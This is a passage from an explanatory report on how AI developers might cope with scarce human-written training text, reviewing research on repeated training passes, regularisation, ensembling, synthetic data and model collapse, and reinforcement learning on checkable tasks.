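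Based on the new law, Lovelace and colleagues recommend that a developer short of text train a larger model for fewer passes, whereas Muennighoff and colleagues recommend a smaller model and more passes. Lovelace's team traced the disagreement to constants that Muennighoff's team took from Hoffmann's experiments. Those constants explain 71% of the variation among Muennighoff's own single-pass runs, while constants fitted to the runs themselves explain 99%. Much of the effective-data formula's apparent success came from correcting this error. The measured result at four passes is therefore more reliable than the formula's exact values at 16 or 40.

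Developers can reduce overfitting with regularisation, which is any method that discourages a model from fitting its training text too closely. One such method, weight decay, shrinks every parameter slightly towards zero at each training step. A parameter stays large only if many examples support it, so the model has more difficulty memorising single pages.

*Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) found that the usual amount of weight decay is much too low when text is scarce. The study looked for the best way to train a model on a fixed dataset with unlimited computation. It used only 200 million tokens, which allowed far more computation per token than a commercial developer can use. With standard settings, too many passes over the text made the loss rise, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. For the larger models,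 the best weight decay was about 30 times the usual value. With that change, the loss kept falling as the models grew, and the 1.4-billion-parameter model did as well as the standard method would have done with 2.09 times as much text.

Lovelace and colleagues found that raising weight decay to ten times its usual value cut *P*, the overfitting penalty constant, by about 70%. Models with strong weight decay did worse when they saw each page only once. The stronger setting helps once a developer has enough computation to make repeated passes or train a model that is large for its dataset. On 250 million tokens, with the largest compute budget they tested, it lowered perplexity from 23.1 to 20.3.

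How much repetition a model can tolerate may also depend on what it learns to predict. Lovelace and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Jinjie Ni and colleagues that reports promising results for diffusion language models, which fill in missing text over several steps. The experiments here mostly use ordinary models that predict the next token, so they don't show whether diffusion models would do better at a larger scale.

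### Ensembling and distillation

Kim and colleagues got a larger gain by training several models, called an ensemble, instead of one. The models learn from the same text but start from different random parameters and see the pages in different orders. The developer then averages their predictions of the next token. This may work because a text often contains several clues to the same answer. A single model tends to learn one of them, while separately trained models may learn different ones.

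Kim and colleagues trained an ensemble of three 300-million-parameter models on 200 million tokens, and it achieved a lower loss than they expected from a single model of any size. Their best ensemble, five models of 1.4 billion parameters each, did as well as the standard method would have with 3.75 times as much text. They estimate that infinitely many, infinitely large models would raise that figure to 5.17. The standard method already included repeated passes over the text, so both figures are gains on top of repetition.

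Running an ensemble takes a lot of computation, because every member has to process every request. Kim and colleagues reduced this computation by distillation, which means training one model, the student, on the output of others. They generated text with eight 300-million-parameter models, mixed it with the original 200 million tokens and trained a single model of the same size on the mixture. The student kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage over a single well-regularised model. Even a student trained on the output of just one model of its own size outperformed that model, provided that the mixture included the original text.

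The improvement in loss carried over to three sets of science and common-sense questions, on which the best ensemble outperformed the best model trained without strong weight decay by an average of 9%. The researchers chose their methods by loss alone and ran these tests only at the end, so they had not tuned the models to the questions.

Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026) worked out how to divide a limited amount of computation among larger models, more passes and more ensemble members in *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*. The best weight decay and learning rate (the size of each training step) change with the model, the dataset and the number of passes, and trying many settings on a large model takes too much computation. They therefore fitted rules to small runs and used them to choose settings for larger ones. On 100 million tokens, the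 earlier recipe's loss fell to 3.35 and then rose with more computation. With the new rules and ensembling, the loss fell below 3.20, a 14% reduction in perplexity.

Baron and colleagues also found a flaw in Lovelace's recipe. For small datasets, its law predicts that the best achievable loss rises once compute passes a modest amount, even though a developer could always leave the extra compute unused. They attribute this to keeping weight decay fixed at every scale and ignoring ensembles. Better settings only postponed the problem. Without ensembling, their own recipe began to do worse than predicted at the largest compute budgets, which were only 12 times those of the runs used to fit it.

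### Scarce text in a larger mixture

Developers often have plenty of general text but little of some particular kind, such as Swahili or advanced mathematics. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (Sedova, Seto and colleagues, 2026) studied this situation in more than 2,000 training runs, with models of 101 million to 805 million parameters. The main experiment mixed up to a billion tokens of German with a practically unlimited supply of English. Repeating the German text kept helping until the models had seen it 15 to 20 times. The fresh English slowed overfitting compared with training on German alone.

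This makes repetition more useful for a language such as Chinese, where usable web text is scarce, than for the web as a whole. Once general text runs out too, the mixture contains no new text, and developers lose the effect that made 15 or 20 passes possible.

Sedova and colleagues also found that developers can filter too strictly. They trained one model on a mixture that included the top 1% of web pages by quality, which supplied only 26 million high-quality tokens to repeat, and another on a mixture that included the top 10%. The second model finished training with a much lower loss (2.33 against 2.80) because it repeated each page less often. A developer short of excellent text may therefore do better to add some good text than to repeat the excellent text more times.

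Repetition and ensembling can also help after the main stage of pre-training. Kim and colleagues continued training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. An ensemble of eight such models averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests, slightly more than the 39.2% of a single model trained on all 73 billion tokens. The researchers call this a 17.5-fold gain in data efficiency, but some of it came from changing the batch size, the amount of text the model processes between updates. On the same 4 billion tokens, that change raised the average score from 30.6% to 34.5%. The 73-billion-token model was trained without it, so the comparison overstates the gain from repetition and ensembling.

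In post-training, a small set of good examples may be worth repeating even when more are available. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that, in training runs of equal length, many passes over a small set of long worked solutions could beat one pass over a larger set.

### Do the gains hold for the largest models?

All these experiments used far less text than a leading developer does. DeepSeek trained its V4 model, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, on 33 trillion tokens, including any repeats.

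| Study | Largest model in the main experiments (parameters) | Largest amount of distinct text |
|---|---|---|
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 8.7 billion | 178 billion tokens |
| Lovelace and colleagues | 1 billion | 6 billion tokens |
| Kim and colleagues, training from scratch | 1.4 billion | 1.6 billion tokens |
| Baron and colleagues | 398 million | 400 million tokens |

The case for a few repeated passes is still fairly good. Muennighoff and colleagues point to Galactica, a 120-billion-parameter model that kept improving over 4.25 passes through its data, although nobody trained a matching model on fresh text for comparison. The overfitting penalty also depends on the ratio of parameters to distinct tokens, which is about 1 to 20 under the Chinchilla rule, much lower than in most of the experiments where overfitting was severe. If Lovelace's law holds for large models, a few passes should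 do them little harm, but Lovelace and colleagues say they "cannot confirm" that their fitted values hold at that scale.

There is less reason to expect the larger gains from weight decay and ensembling. Kim and colleagues estimated similar gains at every dataset size they tested, up to 1.6 billion tokens, which suggests that the advantage does not shrink as data grows. But each model in their best ensemble had seven parameters per token. At that ratio, a model for 100 trillion distinct tokens would need 700 trillion parameters, over 400 times as many as DeepSeek-V4, and the ensemble would need five such models. The twofold gain from weight decay alone came from a model with the same ratio. A model closer to the Chinchilla ratio overfits less, so it has less to gain from a method that prevents overfitting.

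Under Baron and colleagues' rule, adding even a second model to an ensemble is worthwhile only if the computing budget exceeds about 14,000 × *U*^1.9 operations, where *U* is the number of distinct tokens. For 100 trillion distinct tokens, that is roughly 6 × 10^30 operations, about 200 times what a single run on 300 trillion tokens would take under the Chinchilla rule. This figure is only a rough guide, because it extends their rule from 400 million tokens to 100 trillion. But the required computation rises almost with the square of the dataset, so ensembling is much less practical for the whole web than for a small collection. For 4 billion tokens of specialised text, the threshold is about 2.5 × 10^22 operations, less than 1% of the computation in DeepSeek-V4's pre-training by the standard estimate.

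A fivefold gain for the whole stock would still buy only a limited delay. If datasets grow 2.4-fold a year, it would last:

ln 5 / ln 2.4 ≈ 1.8 years

A fivefold gain would move exhaustion from about 2028 to about 2030. The 3.75-fold gain from the ensemble that Kim and colleagues actually trained would delay it by a year and a half, and the twofold gain from weight decay by about ten months. If datasets keep growing 1.5-fold a year, the slower rate in the disclosed figures since 2024, a fivefold gain would delay exhaustion by four years, from late 2031 to about 2035, which is after the period that matters for near-term AGI.

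A forecaster should therefore not add five to Epoch AI's estimate as if developers already had the gain. Developers can rely on the gain from a few passes over the same text, which the estimate already includes, but the rest needs computation that may not be available in time. The methods are more promising for narrow subjects, where a developer can use a lot of computation on each token. They still cannot supply facts or examples that the original text lacks, so a developer who needs those has to find new text or have a model write it.

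## Can text written by models replace text written by people?

A language model can write much faster than people, so a developer short of human text could have a model write more. Training text that a model has written or rewritten is called synthetic data. The data argument against near-term AGI holds only if synthetic data is an inadequate substitute, either because it damages the models trained on it or because they learn too little from it.

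### Rephrased pages, textbooks and worked problems

The simplest method is to have a model rewrite a web page in another form. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) tested two forms, clear Wikipedia-style prose and a question-and-answer conversation. Most of the facts in a rephrased page come from the original.

To produce textbook-style text, developers give a model only a topic, and it writes a chapter with explanations, examples and exercises. The model has no source page, so it has to supply the facts itself. Developers also have models write problems with worked solutions, mostly in mathematics and programming.

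Microsoft and Meta, like Alibaba, say openly that they train on text written by models. Microsoft's Phi models were the first production models to rely on textbook-style text, according to Kang and colleagues. In its report on a later version, Phi-4, Microsoft credits this text with improving reasoning but concedes that it can leave a model weaker on facts. Meta said it used synthetic reasoning data in a separate stage of training Llama 4, between pre-training and post-training. Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) say in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* that rewritten pages are now "a standard ingredient" of pre-training datasets. Outsiders can't tell how much of the leading closed laboratories' training text is synthetic.

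### Model collapse

The best-known objection to synthetic data is that models trained on other models' output get steadily worse. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues called this model collapse in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (*Nature*, 2024). Rare cases disappear first, and after enough generations of models, the output barely resembles the original data.

A bell curve is enough to show the mechanism. Suppose a researcher fits a curve to 100 measurements, draws 100 new numbers from that curve, fits another curve to those, and repeats. If the researcher computes the variance, a measure of spread, by dividing by 100, each new curve has on average 99% of the variance of the one before. After 100 rounds the expected variance, as a fraction of the original, is:

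0.99^100 ≈ 0.37

Shumailov and colleagues divide by 99 instead, which corrects this bias. The expected variance then stays the same, but only because the variance grows a great deal in a few runs. In a typical run it still falls to about 36% of its starting value after 100 rounds, and it eventually reaches zero.

Something similar happens to words. If a word occurs once in a dataset, a new sample of the same size has more than a one-in-three chance of missing it, and a model trained only on that sample cannot bring it back. Larger samples slow this loss. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally proved in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) that a word with *m* occurrences survives *k* rounds with probability at least 1 − e^(−*m*/*k*). A word that occurs 100 times therefore has at least a 99% chance of surviving 20 rounds. This assumes a model that copies word frequencies as well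 as the sample allows. Real models add further errors because they cannot represent every pattern and their training is imperfect.

To test language models, Shumailov and colleagues trained OPT-125m, a 125-million-parameter model from Meta, on a set of Wikipedia articles, which improved its perplexity from 115 to 34. They then had the trained model read each block of 64 tokens from the articles and write the next 64. This produced a dataset as large as the original, which they used to train the next model, and they repeated the process for later generations. They report a loss of "from 20 to 28 perplexity points", which could mean a rise of that many points or a rise from 20 to 28. On either reading, the later models still did far better than OPT-125m had before the training. But the text got much worse. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model continued with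 a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

In a second version of the experiment, each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original articles, and performance fell only slightly. This version is closer to what a developer would do, since developers can keep the human text.

### Keeping the human text

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, tested whether collapse depends on discarding the original data. They trained models of 9 million to 125 million parameters on 470 million tokens of simple children's stories. Each model then wrote a new dataset of the same size. In one series, the new stories replaced the old ones, and loss rose with each generation. In the other, the new stories were added to the old ones, and loss stayed level or fell. The larger dataset accounted for only part of the difference, since models trained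 on purely synthetic datasets that grew at the same rate still got worse, though more slowly.

They also proved a result for linear models that explains the pattern. Every round of fitting adds some random error. If new data replaces old, each round adds the same amount, so the total grows without limit. If the data accumulates, each new batch is a smaller part of the whole, and round *i* adds only 1/*i*² as much as the first. The total then has a ceiling:

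1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6 ≈ 1.64

For a growing but purely synthetic dataset, round *i* adds 1/*i*. That sum also has no limit, but it grows very slowly.

There are two reasons to be cautious about this reply. First, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the "original" stories in kindergarten-level language, so the dataset had few rare cases to lose. Second, when Gerstgrasser and colleagues repeated the experiment with pictures of faces, the error rose slowly even though they kept the original pictures, and the generated faces lost details such as glasses.

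Later theory supports the reply under certain conditions. Barzilai and Shamir (2025), in *When Models Don't Collapse*, proved that accumulating data can prevent collapse even as the human share of the dataset shrinks towards zero. Their proof relies on standard statistical assumptions. They also constructed cases where some of those assumptions don't hold and collapse happens arbitrarily fast, even though the original data remains in the dataset. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (2026) gives an exact criterion for when a repeatedly fitted bell curve collapses.

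Part of the dispute is over what "model collapse" means. *Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025), which shares two authors with the children's-story experiment, found eight definitions in 28 publications. In one case, an image generator's error doubled within five rounds and then levelled off. The researchers who ran that test called it collapse because the model had got worse, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues thought the same chart showed that collapse had been avoided, because the error had stopped growing. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the catastrophic forms of collapse depend on developers deleting their data after every round, which developers don't do. They still consider the loss of rare cases a real threat.

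Synthetic data can also do harm without causing collapse. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that a model trained on accumulated synthetic data can end up worse than one trained on real data alone. The damage may be uneven. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on accumulated synthetic data and tested it on school mathematics. The model's strong skills could improve while its weak ones got worse. That is a serious problem for a developer seeking AGI, because the weak skills most need more data.

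The most pessimistic theoretical result is that a tiny share of synthetic data can stop a model from improving, no matter how much data it gets. *Context Collapse* (2026) gives that share as 0.1%, and Kang and colleagues give it as 1%. They point out that the result comes from simplified mathematical models and a small language model trained on children's stories. Their own, much larger experiments mostly contradicted it.

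### How much rephrased text helps

Kang and colleagues trained over a thousand models with 100 million to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. They mixed pages from Common Crawl with synthetic text, most of it written by a 7-billion-parameter model, and measured how well the trained models predicted other kinds of English text.

Rephrased text on its own was no better than ordinary web text, and the fitted curves suggest it would be worse for larger models. Mixing the two worked much better than using either alone. Given a large data budget, models trained on one-third rephrased text and two-thirds web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than models trained only on web text. The best share of rephrased text settled near 30%. That figure is approximate because the main experiments tested 33% and 67%, and a finer search tested nothing between 20% and 50%.

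Textbook-style text did worse. Models trained on it alone had notably higher loss than models trained on web text. Making it one-third of the training data began to help only after about 20 billion tokens, and making it two-thirds did not help at all. Kang and colleagues think these results match the pattern that theories of model collapse predict, but they trained only one generation of models on synthetic text, so they did not test what happens over several.

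Even a tenfold gain on the whole stock of human text would delay exhaustion by only 2.6 years at the old growth rate. The actual delay would probably be shorter, because Kang's team compared their mixtures with unfiltered web pages. Rewriting a messy page in clear prose gives some of the same benefit as filtering, which Epoch AI's estimate of the stock already assumes.

Training on generated mathematics seems to help only up to a point. Roberts and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment in which Zeyu Qin and colleagues had a 123-billion-parameter model write mathematical text based on web documents, then continued training models of 1 billion to 8 billion parameters on it. The benefit levelled off near 300 billion tokens, a thousandth of Epoch AI's estimate for the whole stock of public human-written text. Larger models reached the plateau with fewer tokens.

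Two studies from 2026 disagree about whether rewriting still helps large models. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, trained models of 14 million to 600 million parameters on fresh documents and up to 16 paraphrases of each. They estimated how much fresh text the paraphrases were worth:

effective data = *D* + η × *D′*

Paraphrased tokens become less valuable relative to fresh ones as more are added, so the total benefit of paraphrasing has a ceiling. With 20 fresh tokens per parameter, the paper's fitted constants imply that paraphrasing can help a 600-million-parameter model at most as much as about 70% more fresh data would, but a 7-billion-parameter model only as much as about 3% more. The paper concludes that paraphrasing is ineffective from 7 billion parameters up, though all the models trained for it had fewer than 700 million.

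Roberts and colleagues trained a model with 22 billion parameters and found that rewriting still helped. They also counted the computation spent on rewriting, which earlier studies had ignored. Rewriting a token takes about 4 operations per parameter of the rewriter, on top of the usual 6 per parameter for training. If the rewriter is the same size as the model being trained, a rewritten token takes two-thirds more computation than a fresh one. Even so, the best share of rewritten text rose with the computation budget, from under 10% in the smallest runs to a predicted 32% at 10^22 operations. At that budget, a model trained on 32% rewritten text did better than otherwise identical models trained on 0%, 50% or 100%. Its average error was 0.983 bits per byte, compared with 1.061 for the model trained only on natural text.

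The disagreement may be smaller than it looks, because the studies measured different things. Qin and colleagues tested their models on held-out documents from the training corpus. Roberts and colleagues averaged over 16 kinds of text, and computer code accounted for about a third of the improvement. On the web pages in C4, replacing a third of the fresh text with rewritten text barely raised the error, from 0.827 to 0.828. Roberts and colleagues also found that rewriting helped less when the original collection was better.

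### Does rewriting add information?

The data-processing inequality, a basic result of information theory, implies that processing a dataset cannot add information about the world that the dataset lacks. If a model learns more from rewritten pages than from the originals, the rewriter may have added things it learned elsewhere, or the new version may make the original content easier to learn. The distinction matters for AGI because a laboratory building the most capable model so far has no stronger model to learn from, so only the second kind of gain can take it further.

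The 22-billion-parameter result looks partly like the first kind. The rewriter, SmolLM2, had been trained on 11 trillion tokens, including collections of mathematics and code that were better than anything in the natural corpus. The rewritten text helped most on code, and the best share of rewritten text reached 100% for both code and mathematics. The rewriter's ability did not strictly limit the new model, which beat SmolLM2 on 10 of the 16 kinds of text with about a tenth of the training computation, though it remained well behind on code.

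If rewriting helped mainly by passing on the rewriting model's knowledge, a model with more knowledge should produce better training text. Kang and colleagues tested this by having Llama models of three sizes rewrite the same pages. The 8-billion-parameter model's versions were more useful for training than the 3-billion model's, but the 70-billion model's were no better than the 8-billion model's, and its Wikipedia-style versions were consistently worse. This counts against the knowledge explanation, but not decisively, because the models trained on these pages had 1 billion parameters and saw only 5 billion tokens. They may have been unable to absorb the extra knowledge in the largest model's versions.

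A better test is to remove the stronger model. In *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on a fixed set of documents. They then searched the set for pairs of documents on similar subjects and trained the model to generate the second when given the first. Next, they used documents from the whole set as prompts to generate new ones. Given a forum post listing coffee houses in San Diego, for example, the model generated an essay on espresso machines and beans. Finally, they trained a new model on the real and synthetic documents together.

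They compared this model with one trained using the same amount of computation on 20 passes through the real documents, and with another trained on far more distinct text.

| | Smaller experiment | Larger experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct real text | 10 billion tokens | 50 billion tokens |
| Synthetic text | 75 billion tokens | 125 billion tokens |
| Total training | 200 billion tokens | 1 trillion tokens |
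| Accuracy with repetition only | 47.7% | 55.4% |
| Gain from synthetic text | 2.3 points | 0.8 points |
| Gain from more distinct real text | 5.5 points | 1.7 points |

On question answering, the synthetic documents gave 42% of the benefit of more real text in the smaller experiment and 48% in the larger. Yang and colleagues suggest that ordinary pre-training misses information already in the collection because it treats each document as unrelated to the others. To write a second document from the first, the model has to infer the idea they share, and the model then learns that idea in other forms from the new documents.

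The result for predicting text is less encouraging. On held-out web pages, adding synthetic documents improved prediction about half as much as adding real text in the smaller experiment, but only a sixth as much in the larger one. In the larger experiment, an automatic checker also found factual errors in 8.7% of the synthetic documents, compared with 1.8% of the real ones. The rate for synthetic documents was 15.1% in the smaller experiment, so a model trained on more text makes fewer mistakes when it writes.

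Roberts and colleagues found a similar gain with a simpler method. They trained a rewriter on one pass through 5 billion tokens of web text, then used its versions of that text to help train another model of the same size. The rewriter learned to follow instructions from 1,000 documents rewritten by a stronger model, but these came to 7 million tokens, or 0.14% of the corpus, too little to carry much knowledge. With natural text alone, more than about three passes made the final models worse. Adding rewritten text gave a lower loss than the best of those runs at every size tested, from 550 million to 3 billion parameters. For the largest model, the best share of rewritten text rose from 13% with enough computation for three passes to 71% with enough for 24.

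That model had fewer than two distinct tokens for each parameter, so some of the gain probably came from reduced overfitting, which matters less at the token-to-parameter ratios leading developers use. The effect on text prediction was also smaller in Yang's larger experiment. For both reasons, it is doubtful that the full gain would carry over to a dataset of 100 trillion tokens.

These experiments are still good evidence that a model can learn more from a collection of text without a stronger teacher. This weakens the claim that progress must stop when new human text runs out. Learning more from the same text doesn't help with subjects it barely covers, such as Bouchard's example of psychotherapy. The missing information has to come from people, measurements or, in subjects such as mathematics and programming, software that checks whether a model's answer is right.

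## Can practice on checkable tasks replace text?

A model can learn from its own attempts at a problem if software can check which attempts succeeded. The software can compare a final answer in mathematics with a known one, or run code against tests. Researchers call this method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. OpenAI brought it to public attention with its o1 model in September 2024 but released few details. DeepSeek described its own version when it released DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025.

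### How the training works

The developer starts with a pre-trained model and a collection of problems that software can check. Training then repeats four steps:

1. The model writes several separate attempts at a problem, including its working.
2. A program checks each final answer and scores it 1 if right and 0 if wrong.
3. The training algorithm makes the successful attempts more probable and the failed ones less probable.
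4. The updated model tries the next problem.

DeepSeek's algorithm compares each attempt with the others at the same problem. The adjustment for attempt *i*, with score *r*ᵢ, is proportional to:

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − average score) / standard deviation of the scores

If two of eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each success gets +1.73 and each failure −0.58. The check covers only the final answer, so the algorithm also reinforces any mistaken steps in a successful attempt.

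DeepSeek first applied this method directly to a pre-trained model, without showing the model any worked solutions. Its answers grew from about 500 tokens to about 9,000 during training, although DeepSeek was not trying to make them longer.

The training signal from practice on checkable tasks does not shrink as developers use up human text. The model writes the attempts, checking them supplies the new information, and developers can reuse a problem because the attempts differ each time.

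A problem also stops improving the model when all attempts at it get the same score, because every score then equals the average and every adjustment is zero. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points this out for problems where every attempt fails, and the same is true where every attempt succeeds. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 7,500 mathematics problems for 20 passes. The share of training spent on problems that the model solved at least seven times in eight rose from 16% to 64%. Success on new problems levelled off at about 72% after five passes. A developer therefore needs a steady supply of problems that the model can solve only some of the time.

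### Does practice add ability or only draw it out?

If practice only makes a model more reliable at what it learned from text, then the text still sets a ceiling. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem. Their measure, pass@*k*, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. For a problem that the model solves with probability *p* on each attempt, the chance is:

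pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

A model that succeeds once in a hundred attempts has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts. Pass@1 therefore measures how reliably the model succeeds, while pass@256 is closer to measuring whether it can succeed at all.

Yue and colleagues compared base models with versions of the same models trained by reinforcement learning. They tested models with 7 billion to 32 billion parameters on mathematics and ran similar tests on programming and problems with pictures. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts.

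Lucky guesses could inflate such a result. Answers in AIME, an American school mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so blind guessing would produce the right one within 256 attempts about 23% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the base model's working for the hardest problems it had solved. They found at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 school arithmetic problems and for five of six AIME problems, leaving out one unclear case.

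They concluded that current training on checkable tasks does not create new reasoning. Training on a stronger model's worked solutions did increase how many problems a model solved, however many attempts it was allowed, but the most capable model has no stronger model to learn from.

Chen and colleagues reply that a fall in pass@256 can hide new ability. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, its pass@256 on that problem is already almost 100%. More practice on the problem cannot raise that figure, but it can narrow the range of approaches the model tries and so leave it unable to solve other problems. When they tracked individual problems, they found that some the base model had failed 256 times became solvable early in training, while a larger number stopped being solvable.

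They then gave most weight to problems that the model seldom or never solved, and penalised wrong answers even when every attempt failed.

| Model | MATH-500, 1 attempt | MATH-500, 256 attempts | AIME 2025, 1 attempt | AIME 2025, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 64.5% | 96.2% | 7.4% | 53.3% |
| Standard training | 77.5% | 93.0% | 10.8% | 46.7% |
| Training weighted to hard problems | 75.6% | 96.6% | 9.9% | 63.3% |

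The weighted method avoided the loss, but the evidence that it added ability is weak. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so the ten-point gain over the base model means three more problems solved. On the other three tests in the study, the gain at 256 attempts was between 0 and 0.4 points.

Cai and colleagues got a larger gain by adding a little teaching. In each of three rounds, they chose about 20 problems at or just beyond the limit of what a model could solve, trained it on a teacher's solutions, and then returned to reinforcement learning. Across five models, pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 points, whereas standard training lowered it by 0.5. Reinforcement learning alone did not produce this gain, but human experts could write about 60 solutions fairly quickly, so a developer without a stronger model might be able to use a similar method.

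### Building new procedures from known steps

Web text is so varied that researchers can rarely tell whether a base model has already seen a method. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, avoided this problem by inventing a puzzle and training a small model on it from scratch. The model first learned rules for replacing short strings of letters with single letters, one replacement at a time. It then had to reduce long strings to a given letter and was rewarded only for the final result. Solving the harder puzzles one replacement at a time would have taken more than the 256 tokens allowed.

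The pre-trained model solved none of the 32 puzzles in the two hardest groups when given 1,024 attempts. After reinforcement learning, it could solve such puzzles within 16 attempts. It had learned to combine several replacements into one valid step, something it had never seen in pre-training, and it reused these shortcuts on other puzzles.

They found the same effect in Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model with 4 billion parameters, when it was simplifying logic circuits. With 16 attempts, the trained model solved 57 of 160 circuits that were too long for the step-by-step route. The version it was trained from rarely solved any in 1,024 attempts. The trained model also correctly applied a simplification it had never been shown or needed in training, on seven of nine circuits.

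This is good evidence that practice can build procedures that the base model almost never produces. But it is narrow evidence, because the puzzles were hard only under the token limit and the model already knew every individual step. When pre-training included few chains of consecutive reductions, the small model never reliably learned the shortcuts.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that practice on solvable steps makes whole solutions possible. Suppose a solution has ten steps and the model gets each right 30% of the time. It completes all ten about six times in a million, so even 1,024 attempts would almost always all fail. If practice on easier problems raises its accuracy on each step to 90%, the model succeeds 35% of the time without having learned any new kind of step.

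Other experiments found smaller gains. In *Select and Improve* (2026), models that had learned only one way of solving a problem stopped improving at about 50% or 60% on harder versions, and reinforcement learning did not teach them another way. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a small model failed before training and solved afterwards, but the base model also solved all of them when allowed 64 attempts. Much of the early improvement came from learning to present answers in the expected format. Another 2,000 steps of training raised accuracy from 30% to 41%, which the paper describes as a modest gain in reasoning.

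That fits an earlier claim from ProRL, a 2025 project on prolonged training. According to Abdulsalam and colleagues, ProRL argued that long enough training lets a model solve some problems that the base model failed even with extensive sampling.

Researchers have also looked inside the models for signs of new ability, with conflicting results. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) found 13 patterns of internal activity linked to reasoning that were absent early in training and present at the end. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) followed a 1-billion-parameter model through 13 stages of training and found no change in how well its internal activity revealed planted arithmetic mistakes. They say that training makes existing knowledge easier to use, although pass@256 in their own experiment rose from 94.5% to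 96.9%, a gain of three problems out of 128, which is too few to be conclusive.

By late 2026 the evidence favoured the view that short training on checkable tasks mostly makes a model more reliable, while longer or better-targeted training can also teach it to combine known steps into new procedures. The base model must still supply those steps. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) cites a theoretical result that reinforcement learning often needs a base model that already gives some probability to good answers. Pre-training text therefore still matters, but it doesn't permanently limit which problems a model can solve.

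These experiments used models of at most 32 billion parameters, so they provide little evidence about how far the largest companies can get with this kind of practice. The dispute also matters less if AGI is defined by the work it can do, because a model that goes from succeeding once in a hundred attempts to succeeding most of the time has become useful, whether or not researchers call the ability new.

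### How much a pass or fail teaches

Practice may be a poor replacement for text because each attempt teaches so little. Toby Ord makes this argument in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). A pass-or-fail result carries at most one bit of information, the amount in a fair coin toss. If a model succeeds with probability *p*, the average information in a result is:

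*H* = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

*H* is one bit when half the attempts succeed and about 0.47 bits when one in ten succeeds, because the outcome is then easier to predict.

DeepSeek-R1 used about 12,000 tokens on an AIME problem. Take an attempt of 10,000 tokens with a one-in-ten chance of success:

0.47 bits / 10,000 tokens ≈ 0.00005 bits per token

In pre-training, by contrast, the model learns from every token. Ord estimates that it gains about 3 bits of information per token for most of the process, roughly 60,000 times as much as from practice on checkable tasks. For a long software task, where an attempt might take a million tokens, the ratio is in the millions.

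These figures are upper limits on what a model could learn from the signal, not measures of its usefulness. Much of the information in a web page is worthless, such as the exact wording of a hasty comment, while knowing whether a solution works is nearly always relevant. Ord acknowledges this, and adds that partial credit could supply more than one bit per attempt. His best guess as to why the method has worked so well with so little information is that it teaches narrow skills in depth, whereas pre-training teaches a little about everything. DeepMind's game-playing programs became far better than people at single games, but training on one game usually made it harder for them to learn another.

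### The electricity claim

Bouchard's figure for the electricity that more reinforcement learning would need comes from a different paper by Ord, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, which starts from two charts that OpenAI published with o1. Using 100 times as much computation to answer each question raised the AIME score from about 20% to 80%, while using 100 times as much for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that slower rate, going from 20% to 80% through reinforcement learning would take two such increases, or 10,000 times as much computation.

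He then compared this with pre-training. Each model from GPT-2 to GPT-4 used about 100 times as much pre-training computation as the one before. Two earlier studies suggested that computation at the time of answering would have to grow about 1,000-fold to match the gain from one model to the next. Squaring that figure gives a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning computation for the same gain.

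The early increases in reinforcement learning were small enough for developers to manage because they started from almost nothing. But xAI indicated in July 2025 that its Grok 4 model had used about as much computation for reinforcement learning as for pre-training. From there, ten times as much reinforcement learning makes the whole training run 5.5 times as large. Ord calculates that a millionfold increase over Grok 4 would take five years of the world's electricity.

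A rough check suggests that Ord's figure is reasonable, and it may even be low if the millionfold multiplier is right. The world generates about 30,000 terawatt-hours a year, so five years' output divided by a million is 150 gigawatt-hours for Grok 4. The 200,000 chips xAI used would consume that much in about 22 days if each drew 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling. A three-month run would use about four times as much.

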